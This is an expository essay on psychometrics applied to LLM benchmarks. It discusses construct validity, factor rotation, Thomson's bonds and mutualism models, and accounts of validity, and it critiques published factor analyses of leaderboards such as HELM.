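# Why the structure in language model benchmark results is hard to interpret: opaque models or vaguely defined constructs

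## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. Once trained, it can answer questions, write code and summarise documents. Developers, buyers and regulators compare LLMs by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Public leaderboards collect the scores of hundreds or thousands of models on several benchmarks.

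Benchmark designers usually name the ability they mean to test, such as reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. If these names described the results well, scores on reasoning benchmarks would rise and fall together across models, and somewhat independently of scores on knowledge benchmarks. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, a statistical method from psychology that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. These variables often match none of the names. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) scored 60 LLMs on 44 benchmarks and reduced the results to eight such variables. GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and TriviaQA (general trivia) are both question-answering tests, yet they fell under different variables, while a mathematics benchmark shared a variable with a benchmark that tests whether summaries are faithful.

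A stranger case comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes what remains in a large set of scores after removing the general tendency of strong models to do well everywhere. Models that scored high on the next pattern were relatively good at operating a computer and doing office work, and relatively poor at vision tasks and some hard mathematics. The author could not find a good name for this pattern until a colleague looked at the numbers and said "it's Claude". The five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The pattern is only borderline distinguishable from noise, but if it is real, it identifies one company's models rather than an ability that a benchmark designer had in mind.

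Benchmarks that share a category name rank models only somewhat more similarly than benchmarks that don't. On its benchmarking site, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation (agreement in how two benchmarks order the models) of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Researchers also disagree about how many hidden variables there are. Maimon and colleagues found eight, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports just one, from 156 LLMs on ten benchmarks.

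### Constructs and construct validity

Nobody can observe reasoning directly, the way one can measure a person's height. Psychologists use the term "construct" for an attribute like this, which a test can measure only indirectly. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

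The question arises when someone treats a test score as a sign of an underlying quality that has no agreed measure. It need not arise for an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks only to predict good work, because the employer can check the scores against later performance. Cronbach and Meehl also insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An LLM's score on a set of school word problems might support the claim that it can solve such problems, but give much weaker support to the claim that it can reason mathematically.

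Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that people who use leaderboards typically treat a benchmark score as a measure of an intended construct such as reasoning. This assumes that a hidden variable exists, that the answers to the items reflect it, and that adding up the answers is a sensible way to estimate it. Factor analysis makes these assumptions explicit enough to test.

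### The factor model

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that an analyst infers from the correlations among scores. A loading is a number saying how strongly a benchmark or item depends on a latent factor. In the notation of Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the basic equation is:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one LLM's scores on p benchmarks, and f is the list of its positions on k latent factors, where k is smaller than p. L is a table of loadings with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. The list e holds the part of each benchmark score that the factors do not account for, such as the effect of an odd answer format, confusing wording or chance. Each LLM has its own x, f and e, but all LLMs share the same L, which is a substantial assumption when they differ in design and training.

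Take three benchmarks and a single factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the analyst has rescaled all the scores and the factor to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and that the leftovers are unrelated to the factor and to one another. The factor is then the only thing any two benchmarks have in common, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings:

- first and second benchmark: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
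- first and third: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- second and third: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, here 81, 64 and 49 per cent. The rest is specific to the benchmark.

In practice the analyst works back from the correlations to the loadings. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 and dividing by 0.56 gives 0.81, and the square root of that is the first loading, 0.9. Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so three benchmarks provide almost no test of whether one factor is enough, but a fourth benchmark does provide one. If its loading is 0.6, it should correlate with the others at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. If it instead correlates with the third at 0.70, one factor is not enough, and the analyst must add another or accept that those two benchmarks share something beyond the common factor.

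All the correlations in this example are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. A single factor on which every test loads is called a general factor. The same three correlations would give the same loadings whether the benchmarks were labelled "reasoning", "knowledge" or nothing, so any name for the factor has to be based on something other than the correlations.

How a factor gets its name depends on whether the factor analysis is exploratory or confirmatory. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher lets the data determine every loading and interprets the factors afterwards. Maimon and colleagues extracted their eight factors first, then had two language models propose names based on the benchmarks that loaded most heavily on each. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies a structure beforehand by fixing some loadings at zero, so that a history benchmark,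 for example, cannot load on the mathematics factor. The researcher then checks how well the correlations implied by that structure fit the observed ones. Hardy and colleagues compared six candidate structures on one leaderboard, ranging from a separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark to a single general factor behind every item. A confirmatory analysis can reveal that the structure the researcher expected fits the data poorly, which an exploratory analysis cannot do, but it can only compare structures that somebody thought to propose.

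Many studies of LLMs instead use principal component analysis, which is easily confused with factor analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the total variance as possible. A factor is meant to explain only the variance that benchmarks share. Kearns shows that principal components amount to the equation above with e set to zero, as if no benchmark had any quirks of its own. In the small example, the factor accounts for about 65 per cent of the total variance in the three benchmarks, while the first principal component captures about 76 per cent because it includes some of what is specific to each. The component also raises the weakest benchmark's loading from 0.70 to about 0.83, which makes that benchmark look more typical than it is. Two studies using different methods could therefore report quite different percentages for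 the same data. Epoch AI's Claude pattern is a principal component, so some of it may be benchmark quirks.

### Three explanations

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, studied 1,543 LLMs on six benchmarks and found a general factor, plus some correlations between benchmarks that this factor did not explain. Correcting the scores for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions made those remaining correlations harder rather than easier to make sense of. To explain why the factors are so hard to interpret, Federiakin suggested that the benchmarks might define their target abilities too vaguely, or that LLMs might represent the world in ways that differ significantly from ours, but did not choose between the two.

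The first suggestion, the vagueness explanation, is that the structure is hard to interpret because benchmarks do not define what they measure. Federiakin notes that many benchmark papers spend only a couple of sentences on the trait they measure, whereas defining the trait is among the slowest parts of building a test for people. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only about half offered any evidence of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl give an example of the trouble this causes. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not.

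If vagueness is the problem, benchmarks that share a label should often rank models differently. But different rankings alone are ambiguous. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks could mean that at least one of them is invalid, or that each measures a different but legitimate idea of reasoning. A more demanding prediction is that benchmarks built to a common, explicit definition should agree more closely than those that only share a label, and that the factors behind them should be easier to name.

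Federiakin's other suggestion is the opacity explanation, that the structure is hard to interpret because models work in ways that human categories do not describe. This mismatch would remain even if a company published every number inside a model. Words like "reasoning" and "comprehension" come from long experience with people, in whom certain skills tend to go together. LLMs acquire their skills differently, so those skills may group differently. As a hypothetical example, tasks might cluster in LLMs according to how often similar texts appear in the training data, which would cut across every category in a psychology textbook. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly suggests that AI may require a different range of tests than people do, much as we test children and adults differently.

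This explanation implies that better definitions will not be enough. If it is right, LLMs' scores should show a structure unlike the human one even on tests that psychologists have defined carefully and validated on people. If vague definitions were the only problem, these tests should produce factors we can recognise.

Another possible explanation is that the structure is an artefact of model size, release date, the choice of models or the statistical method, in which case neither the benchmarks nor the models are to blame. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so arithmetic and history scores will correlate across a mixed group of small and large models even if they are uncorrelated among models of the same size. Kearns argues that the factors in earlier studies often stand in for size in this way. Cronbach and Meehl raised a similar problem in psychology, remarking that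 an intelligence-test item correlating at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would surely be suspect. In Zhu's data, from a leaderboard of recent models, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor.

The correlations also depend on which models are included. Hardy and colleagues point out that leaderboard entries are not independent, because many are modified or merged versions of a few base models, and that a popular family can skew the correlations towards its own profile. Kearns doubts that there is a stable population of LLMs to sample from, since companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the available models change quickly.

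Zhu notes that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data. The study that found one factor used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same shape. Maimon and colleagues used a more permissive rule and kept eight. They also had different models and many more benchmarks, so the rule may not fully explain the difference. If the artefact explanation is right, the structure should shift when researchers change the sample, control for size or date, or switch methods. But a stable structure could still be an artefact, because every available sample might be skewed in the same direction.

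More than one of these explanations can be true at once. On a single leaderboard, model size could produce most of the general factor, loose definitions could spread the reasoning benchmarks across the smaller factors, and a real difference between LLMs and people could explain some of the rest. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar problem. They listed what a researcher might conclude from a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was a poor test of it. Vagueness, opacity and artefact correspond fairly well to these three conclusions. The match is imperfect because a benchmark without a clear definition has no definite construct that it could fail to measure.

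The overlap makes single findings hard to interpret. Two reasoning benchmarks might give conflicting results because their designers meant different things by "reasoning". The results might also conflict because LLMs solve the two sets of problems by unrelated means, even though people who do well on one do well on the other. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs tests that have been well studied in humans, a varied sample of models, and a way to hold model size constant. Few studies so far have had all three.

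## Theory: what a statistical factor can and cannot tell us

Even with error-free scores from a large and varied set of LLMs, the correlations between benchmarks would not show what the underlying factors are. Different sets of factors can produce the same correlations, and very different causes can produce the same single factor. How much this limits a researcher depends on what makes a test valid, which psychologists have debated since the 1950s.

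### Rotation

Suppose an analyst studies several benchmarks of type A and several of type B, and finds two uncorrelated factors. Each type A benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on the first factor and 0.4 on the second. Each type B benchmark has loadings of 0.8 and −0.4. To get the correlation between two benchmarks, the analyst multiplies their loadings on each factor and adds the products:

- two type A benchmarks: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80
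- two type B benchmarks: 0.8 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.80
- one of each type: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = 0.48

These loadings suggest a general ability that helps on every benchmark, plus a contrast. An LLM that scores high on the contrast does relatively well on type A and relatively badly on type B.

The analyst could also plot each benchmark as a point, with its two loadings as coordinates, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees without moving the points. If the analyst then flips the sign of one axis, which only changes which end counts as high, type A benchmarks have loadings of about 0.85 and 0.28, and type B benchmarks about 0.28 and 0.85. The correlation is still 0.85² + 0.28² = 0.80 within a type and 2 × 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.48 between types. But the loadings now suggest two overlapping skills, one that matters mostly for type A and one that matters mostly for type B, and no general ability.

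Rotating the axes by any other angle would also leave the expected scores unchanged. In the equation x = Lf + e, let R be the table of numbers that rotates the axes and Rᵀ the table that rotates them back. Applying both has no effect, so Lf = (LR)(Rᵀf). The loadings change from L to LR and each LLM's positions change from f to Rᵀf, but their product stays the same. For example, an LLM that is one unit above average on both the general ability and the contrast is, after a 45-degree rotation, 1.41 units above average on skill A and exactly average on skill B. An analyst using the original axes would describe it as a strong generalist with a leaning towards A, while one using the rotated axes would describe it as a specialist in A. Both would expect it to score 1.2 on type A benchmarks and 0.4 on type B.

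If the analyst lets the factors correlate with each other, a third reading fits equally well.

| Reading | Type A loadings | Type B loadings | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability plus a contrast | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.80 and −0.40 | 0 |
| Two overlapping skills | 0.85 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.85 | 0 |
| Two separate but correlated skills | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | 0.60 |

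Even the number of factors is uncertain. Three factors give the same correlations as two if one is a general factor with loadings of 0.69 on every benchmark and the other two each cover one type of benchmark, with loadings of 0.57.

Analysts usually choose a rotation in which each benchmark loads heavily on as few factors as possible. Such factors are easier to name, but that is not evidence about LLMs. A confirmatory analysis can remove the freedom to rotate, but only because the researcher has assumed one interpretation in advance.

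When all the correlations between benchmarks are positive (a "positive manifold"), the first component in a principal component analysis always weights every benchmark in the same direction, and every later component must mix positive and negative weights. The method therefore produces a general ability followed by contrasts from any positive manifold. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes van Bork and colleagues, who take a similar view of factor models in psychology, that any data with a positive manifold will support a general factor, whether or not one exists.

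*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found this pattern in 19 LLMs on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance and weighted all five benchmarks almost equally. The second accounted for about 7 per cent and separated GSM8K (school word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) from MATH (competition problems) and GPQA, which Krakauer describes as a contrast between execution and reasoning. Rotating the two components by 45 degrees gives two overlapping skills instead. GSM8K would load about 0.93 on an execution skill and 0.41 on a reasoning skill, GPQA would load about 0.44 and 0.91, and each skill would account for about 48 per cent of the variance. The 90 per cent figure therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as on the LLMs.

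Krakauer also removed the first component, found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Most of that result is arithmetic. After subtracting a component that weights five benchmarks about equally, each LLM's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so an LLM that is high on one must be low on others. If the leftover scores have equal variances, their average correlation must be −0.25. The positive correlations between MATH and GPQA (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53) are more informative, but with only 19 LLMs, even these are uncertain.

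### One factor without one cause

When a single general factor explains all the correlations, there is nothing to rotate, but the factor's cause can still be disputed. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests were all positively correlated, a pattern called a positive manifold. He proposed that one general intelligence, which he called g, was the cause. His contemporary Godfrey Thomson spent decades arguing that the pattern does not imply a single cause.

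In the account that Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, gives, the mind contains a large number N of small elements, which he calls bonds. Here one can think of them as small independent skills. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and some tests draw on more than others. Suppose the skills vary equally and independently from one test-taker to the next, and a test score is the sum of the skills the test draws on. The correlation between two tests then follows in four steps:

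1. A test that uses a fraction p of the skills has a variance of pN.
2. A test that uses a fraction q has a variance of qN.
3. If the selections are random, the tests share pqN skills on average, and this is their covariance.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances: pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq).

In Thomson's example, four tests use 90, 72, 54 and 36 of 108 bonds. The first two tests use five sixths and four sixths of the bonds, so they most probably share 60 and correlate at about 0.75. For tests that use proportions p and q of the bonds, the correlation at the most probable overlap is √(pq), which equals √p times √q. The correlations are therefore exactly those of a single factor with loadings of √p, here 0.91, 0.82, 0.71 and 0.58. An analyst who saw only the correlations would find a perfect general factor, although the tests have 108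 unrelated causes and no general one. Thomson also gives a different set of causes that fits the same correlations exactly, with six shared factors, none of them common to all four tests.

The formula gives only an average, and a particular set of tests might overlap more or less than expected. Thomson measured how much this matters using a property of the one-factor model. If a single factor explains the correlations among four tests, then r₁₃ × r₂₄ must equal r₁₄ × r₂₃, where r₁₃ is the correlation between tests 1 and 3, and so on. He calculated the difference between the two products for every way in which four tests of fixed sizes could draw on six bonds, and found that it averaged zero with a variance of 0.040. With twelve bonds there were 1,078,110 cases, and the variance fell to 0.018. The variance continues to fall in roughly inverse proportion to the number of bonds, so with thousands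 of them an almost perfect general factor is close to certain. Thomson concluded that such a factor is a sign that the mind has very little structure, since any skill can combine with any other. Only departures from a single factor would indicate structure.

The same reasoning applies to LLMs. Hypothetically, a benchmark question might draw on thousands of small skills, such as recalling a formula, keeping track of a negation or formatting the answer as required. If LLMs differed in which of these skills they had, and benchmarks drew on them fairly indiscriminately, a strong general factor would appear even without a general reasoning ability to produce it.

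Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that this restates Spearman's theory. The result √(pq) is the product of two general-factor loadings, and Thomson introduced those loadings by assuming that tests differ in how many bonds they use. A bond that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so in Tredoux's view Thomson only divided general intelligence into parts. Thomson also did not explain how a mind would select the right bonds for a task or coordinate them.

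Tredoux is right about the algebra, and right that chance produces nothing unless the tests draw on a common pool. But the difference between one cause and a thousand independent ones still matters a great deal to anyone hoping to learn how LLMs work. If Thomson's model holds, two LLMs can score the same on the general factor while sharing very few skills, and a search inside them for the thing the factor measures will fail.

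More correlations will not settle whether Spearman's or Thomson's model is right. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived Thomson's model as a serious competitor to Spearman's, and a follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, describes the two as statistically indistinguishable despite their radically different pictures of the brain. The notes in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) propose looking beyond correlations. If there are fewer factors than tests, the expected scores of all test-takers must lie on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, but they need not if there are more bonds than tests. This idea is more practical for LLMs than for people, because researchers can run an LLM many times to average out chance. The stable quirks of each benchmark would still be a problem, because they also push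 scores off the plane and do not average out.

Krakauer applies the dispute to LLMs. If the positive manifold comes from a mechanism that LLMs share, such as their architecture or training objective, the general factor has a cause somewhat like the one Spearman proposed. If the manifold comes from shared training texts or from steady improvement over time, the factor is only a statistical summary. Epoch AI similarly distinguishes a "deep" world, with a real general ability, from a "contingent" one, in which developers happen to improve many skills together.

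Krakauer tried to settle the question by checking whether the smaller groupings persisted between two periods, with eight LLMs in one and seven in the other. With each period's general component removed, GSM8K and GPQA correlated at −0.74 in the earlier period and −0.77 in the later one, but the correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer interpreted the stable negative correlation as a sign of mechanism and the changing one as a product of the particular LLMs. Samples this small provide little evidence, and persistence would not favour Spearman, because benchmarks that drew on the same overlapping skills in both periods would also show a stable pattern.

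### Skills that help one another grow

Thomson's model does not easily explain some findings about people. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three that the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests load heavily on the general factor, although they should draw on few bonds. Scores for repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks should share many bonds. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although the model implies a general decline. In a later review, *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) were less sure that these findings are robust.

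The 2006 paper proposes mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to grow. The authors borrowed the equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term describes growth that starts fast and levels off at Kᵢ, and the second adds the help from the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

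A simulation modelled 1,000 people with 16 abilities under three sets of assumptions. In the first, each ability had its own limit, the limits were unrelated, and no ability helped another. The final levels were uncorrelated. In the second, the limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if a common resource such as neural speed governed them all. The abilities then also correlated at about 0.5, and one factor fitted them well. In the third, the mutualism simulation, the limits were unrelated but every ability helped every other with a strength of 0.05. The abilities again correlated at about 0.5 and one factor fitted well, because small differences in a person's average limit had spread to all their abilities. One simulated person might do well because of a high limit for memory and another because of a high limit for language, and no single quantity made both of them good.

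The result held when about 5 per cent of the interactions were harmful. When abilities helped each other strongly within four groups (0.08) and weakly between groups (0.02), the simulation produced four correlated factors with a general factor above them, much like those found in human tests. The equal-strength version implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Other versions, such as one in which the abilities help each other around a circle, match no factor model, so correlations could in principle rule out some forms of mutualism, but not all.

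The evidence for mutualism in people comes from tracking how their abilities develop. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites findings that vocabulary growth improves the ability to solve visual pattern puzzles, and vice versa. Critics argue that the general factor is already stable at age three, before abilities could have helped each other enough to produce it. Mutualism theorists dispute this.

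Something similar could happen in LLMs if training on code improved logical inference and training on logic improved coding. But the simulation assumes that abilities help each other in the same way in every test-taker, which may not be true of LLMs from different companies, with different architectures and training data. We can't tell from the scores of trained LLMs whether their abilities helped each other or had a common cause, but we might be able to tell from controlled training runs or interventions on models.

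### Reflective and formative measures

The general factor causes the scores in Spearman's theory, but only summarises them in Thomson's theory and the mutualism model. Measurement theorists call the first relationship reflective and the second formative.

Van der Maas and colleagues' 2017 review illustrates reflective and formative measurement with thermometers and economic indexes. If several mediocre thermometers record readings in many places, a factor analysis will recover temperature. This measurement is reflective because temperature causes the readings. An economic index summarises how companies are doing but does not make any of them succeed. Any causation runs from the companies' performance to the index, so the measurement is formative.

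In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) writes the reflective model as y = Λη + ε. This is x = Lf + e in different notation, with η as the construct. The formative model, η = γ′x + ζ, reverses the dependence, where γ gives the weight of each observed cause and ζ stands for omitted causes. Kruasom distinguishes both from a composite, c = w′x, which is only a weighted sum. The average score on a leaderboard is a composite.

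This difference affects how to interpret uncorrelated scores. Suppose a "reasoning" benchmark contains logic puzzles and planning problems, and LLMs' scores on the two parts do not correlate. If reasoning is a single ability that produces both sets of scores (the reflective reading), the benchmark has a serious problem. If "reasoning" just means being good at both kinds of task (the formative reading), the scores don't need to correlate, just as an index of living standards can combine income and life expectancy without assuming that they are correlated. Dropping the planning problems would make the benchmark somewhat less precise on the reflective reading, but on the formative reading it would change what the benchmark measures.

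Factor analysis cannot show which reading is right, because it assumes the reflective one. Kruasom warns that a good fit does not establish that a common cause exists, since direct interactions between the indicators or a shared test format could produce similar correlations. The benchmark's designers have to state which reading they intend. If they have not, a weak correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is not evidence for or against either benchmark. This gives the vagueness explanation some support even without examining how LLMs work.

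### Three accounts of validity

Designers would need to say different things depending on what validity is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of validity from psychology and education.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues gave the strictest definition of validity in 2004. On their causal account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions. If a test's general factor came from Thomson's bonds, the test would not be a valid measure of general intelligence, however well one factor fitted the scores, because there would be no general intelligence to cause them.

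Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane focused on how people use scores rather than on the attribute. On their inferential account, validity depends on whether evidence supports a particular conclusion from a score, such as that an LLM that passes a medical exam can safely advise patients. This doesn't require showing that medical competence exists as a thing inside the LLM. Messick also considered the consequences of using a test relevant to its validity.

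Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account relies on a nomological network, a set of stated relations among constructs and between constructs and observations. A construct gets its meaning from these relations. Reasoning, for example, might be defined as whatever improves performance on syllogisms and number sequences, correlates with working memory and is largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. A test of reasoning is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the network implies.

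### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben argues that the nomological account suits LLMs best. The causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for an LLM to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. Defenders of the causal account could point to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal components that produce an LLM's behaviour. Freiesleben replies that this research has succeeded mostly on narrow matters, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge or how an LLM adds numbers, and that nobody has shown a robust link from internal structures to something as broad as reasoning.

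A strict defender of the theory could then conclude that LLM benchmarks measure no capabilities. Freiesleben thinks this discards useful language, since talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what LLMs do. A more relaxed defender could equate the capability with the behaviour. But doing well on one kind of task does not cause an LLM to do well on another, so this version loses the causal part of the theory and is much like a nomological network.

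Freiesleben objects that the inferential account gives too little guidance on what a word like "reasoning" means. If validity covers every inference and every consequence of using a score, it is hard to say where anyone has established it. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network. Freiesleben therefore treats the two accounts as partly complementary, and expects the inferential one to become more useful once capabilities are more clearly defined and attention shifts to the legal and ethical use of scores.

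The case study applies the network approach to reasoning. It starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The procedure has four stages:

1. State the network before building any benchmark. It should list the tasks that make up reasoning and say how reasoning relates to other capabilities. In the example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence.
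2. Build a benchmark for each task. One task is to continue sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where the next number is 21. The items should represent the task fairly and should not appear in the LLM's training data. Two independent benchmarks of the same task should agree closely, and if a company wants to use the scores to choose an LLM for filling in tax forms, they should predict success at that job.
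3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, and check whether it correlates with other capabilities as the network says it should.
4. Resolve any conflicts by changing the benchmarks, the network or both.

The last stage is the hardest. Freiesleben notes that some studies suggest LLMs can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, whereas in people the two go together. The working-memory test may be a bad test for LLMs, or reasoning may relate to other capabilities differently in LLMs than in people. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same ambiguity in failed predictions, and philosophers of science call it the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben advises that we should often suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have only begun to adopt careful validation methods.

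Borsboom doubts that networks can single out psychological terms, because few of these terms have definite enough relations. Freiesleben answers that networks in psychology are sparse because psychologists cannot give the same people hundreds of tests, while researchers can easily give an LLM as many benchmarks as they like. But a hundred more benchmarks of types A and B would not resolve the rotation example, because the general-plus-contrast reading and the two-skills reading imply the same correlations for all of them. New kinds of evidence would help more than new scores of the same kind. Cronbach and Meehl's networks included experiments and studies of how people arrive at their answers, but Freiesleben mostly reduces the network to constraints on correlations between benchmarks.

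Borsboom's other objection is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben accepts that correlations cannot prove a causal structure, but if one exists, the expected correlations should appear, so their absence would count against the theory. Even if none exists, a good match with the expected correlations gives some justification for describing LLMs in the vocabulary of human psychology. This is a reasonable defence of "reasoning" as a convenient description, but it does not justify concluding that an LLM solved a problem because it is good at reasoning.

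Freiesleben's case study also has a mismatch between its theory and its scoring. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* points out that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory rests on a reflective model, in which a capability causes the task scores. Freiesleben scores reasoning as a weighted average of tasks, which is a composite. If syllogisms and number sequences turned out to be uncorrelated in LLMs, that would count against the human theory, but researchers could still compute the average and call it reasoning. The procedure needs a rule for when the parts of a capability are too weakly related to share one name.

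If reasoning and emotional intelligence are expected to be unrelated, scores on benchmarks for the two should not correlate. Among LLMs, however, benchmarks tend to correlate even across categories, so many would fail this kind of test. Freiesleben would attribute such a failure to either a bad benchmark or a wrong network, but the correlation could also be an artefact.

### Can anyone tell opacity from vagueness?

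On the causal account, vagueness is a fault in the test's documentation, because nobody has said which attribute should cause the scores, while opacity means that the actual causes of LLMs' scores do not correspond to the attributes people have names for. This account gives researchers the clearest question to answer, but Thomson's model and mutualism show that correlations cannot identify the causes. Researchers who hold this view therefore have to look inside LLMs or experiment on their training, and this kind of evidence is the hardest to get.

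The inferential account makes the difference between vagueness and opacity easier to test but less deep. A benchmark is vague if its designers never say what a high score should allow us to conclude. Opacity shows up when a conclusion that is sound for people fails for LLMs. Suppose the designers of a logic test say that high scorers should also be good at spotting contradictions in contracts, and this is true of people but not of LLMs. Vagueness is not to blame, because the designers stated the inference clearly. A researcher can find this out without deciding whether logical ability is real. The failure still has several possible causes, including that the LLMs had memorised the test, and the account offers no particular way to choose among them.

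On the nomological account, whether the difficulty comes from vague constructs or opaque models depends on when the researcher writes the network down. A benchmark with no stated network has a vaguely defined construct. If a network holds for people but fails for LLMs, even after checks on the benchmarks and the sample, that is evidence that the models are opaque. The researcher may then revise the network to fit LLMs, but on this account doing so changes the meaning of "reasoning". It then becomes hard to tell whether LLMs reason differently from people or we have been using the wrong definition of reasoning for them. Freiesleben's advice to suspect the benchmark first also favours the vagueness explanation. That advice is sensible for a hastily assembled benchmark, but less so for a test that psychologists have refined over decades.

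## Factor analyses of public leaderboards

Researchers who have run factor analyses on public leaderboards agree that LLMs' scores on different benchmarks are nearly always positively correlated, but they disagree about what other structure the scores have. Published analyses have kept one, three, five or eight factors, and the factors in one analysis seldom match those in another.

### Three factors from 29 models

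Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, carried out what they believed was the first study of this kind. They took the scores of 29 LLMs from HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford University, and dropped tasks that had many missing scores or no clear link to a cognitive ability. On the remaining 27 tasks the average correlation was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance:

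- comprehension, with high loadings for answering questions about a passage and summarising news articles
- language modelling, with high loadings for predicting the next words in various kinds of English text
- reasoning, with high loadings for school mathematics and abstract pattern problems

Fit indices measure how closely the correlations implied by a factor model match the observed ones. The three-factor model fit poorly. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) was 0.26, where 0 is a perfect match and they usually want 0.08 or less. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better when there are few cases. This produced nearly the same three groups of tasks, but it used the same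 29 models, so it could not correct for anything unusual about them.

The sample was unusual. On the reasoning factor, where the average model scores zero, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 3.1 and 3.6. An Anthropic model came next with 1.0, and the other 26 models fell between about −0.6 and 0.6. The two OpenAI models account for 78 per cent of this factor's variance, calculated by squaring and adding up the published scores. Any task on which those two did exceptionally well would load on the factor, whether or not it required reasoning.

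This may explain some odd results. The two tasks with the highest loadings on "reasoning" were TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Two tasks that require deductive logic had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggested that TruthfulQA and BBQ require a model to work out the answer instead of relying on stored knowledge. But OpenAI had trained both models to follow instructions, which could have made them more truthful and less biased regardless of how well they reason.

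The language modelling factor depends even more on a single case, a small OpenAI model that scored −4.0 and accounts for 56 per cent of the variance. Instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow users' requests) also tended to score lower on this factor, with a correlation of −0.50. This makes sense because instruction tuning moves a model away from plain next-word prediction, but it means that the factor partly reflects whether developers chose to instruction-tune a model.

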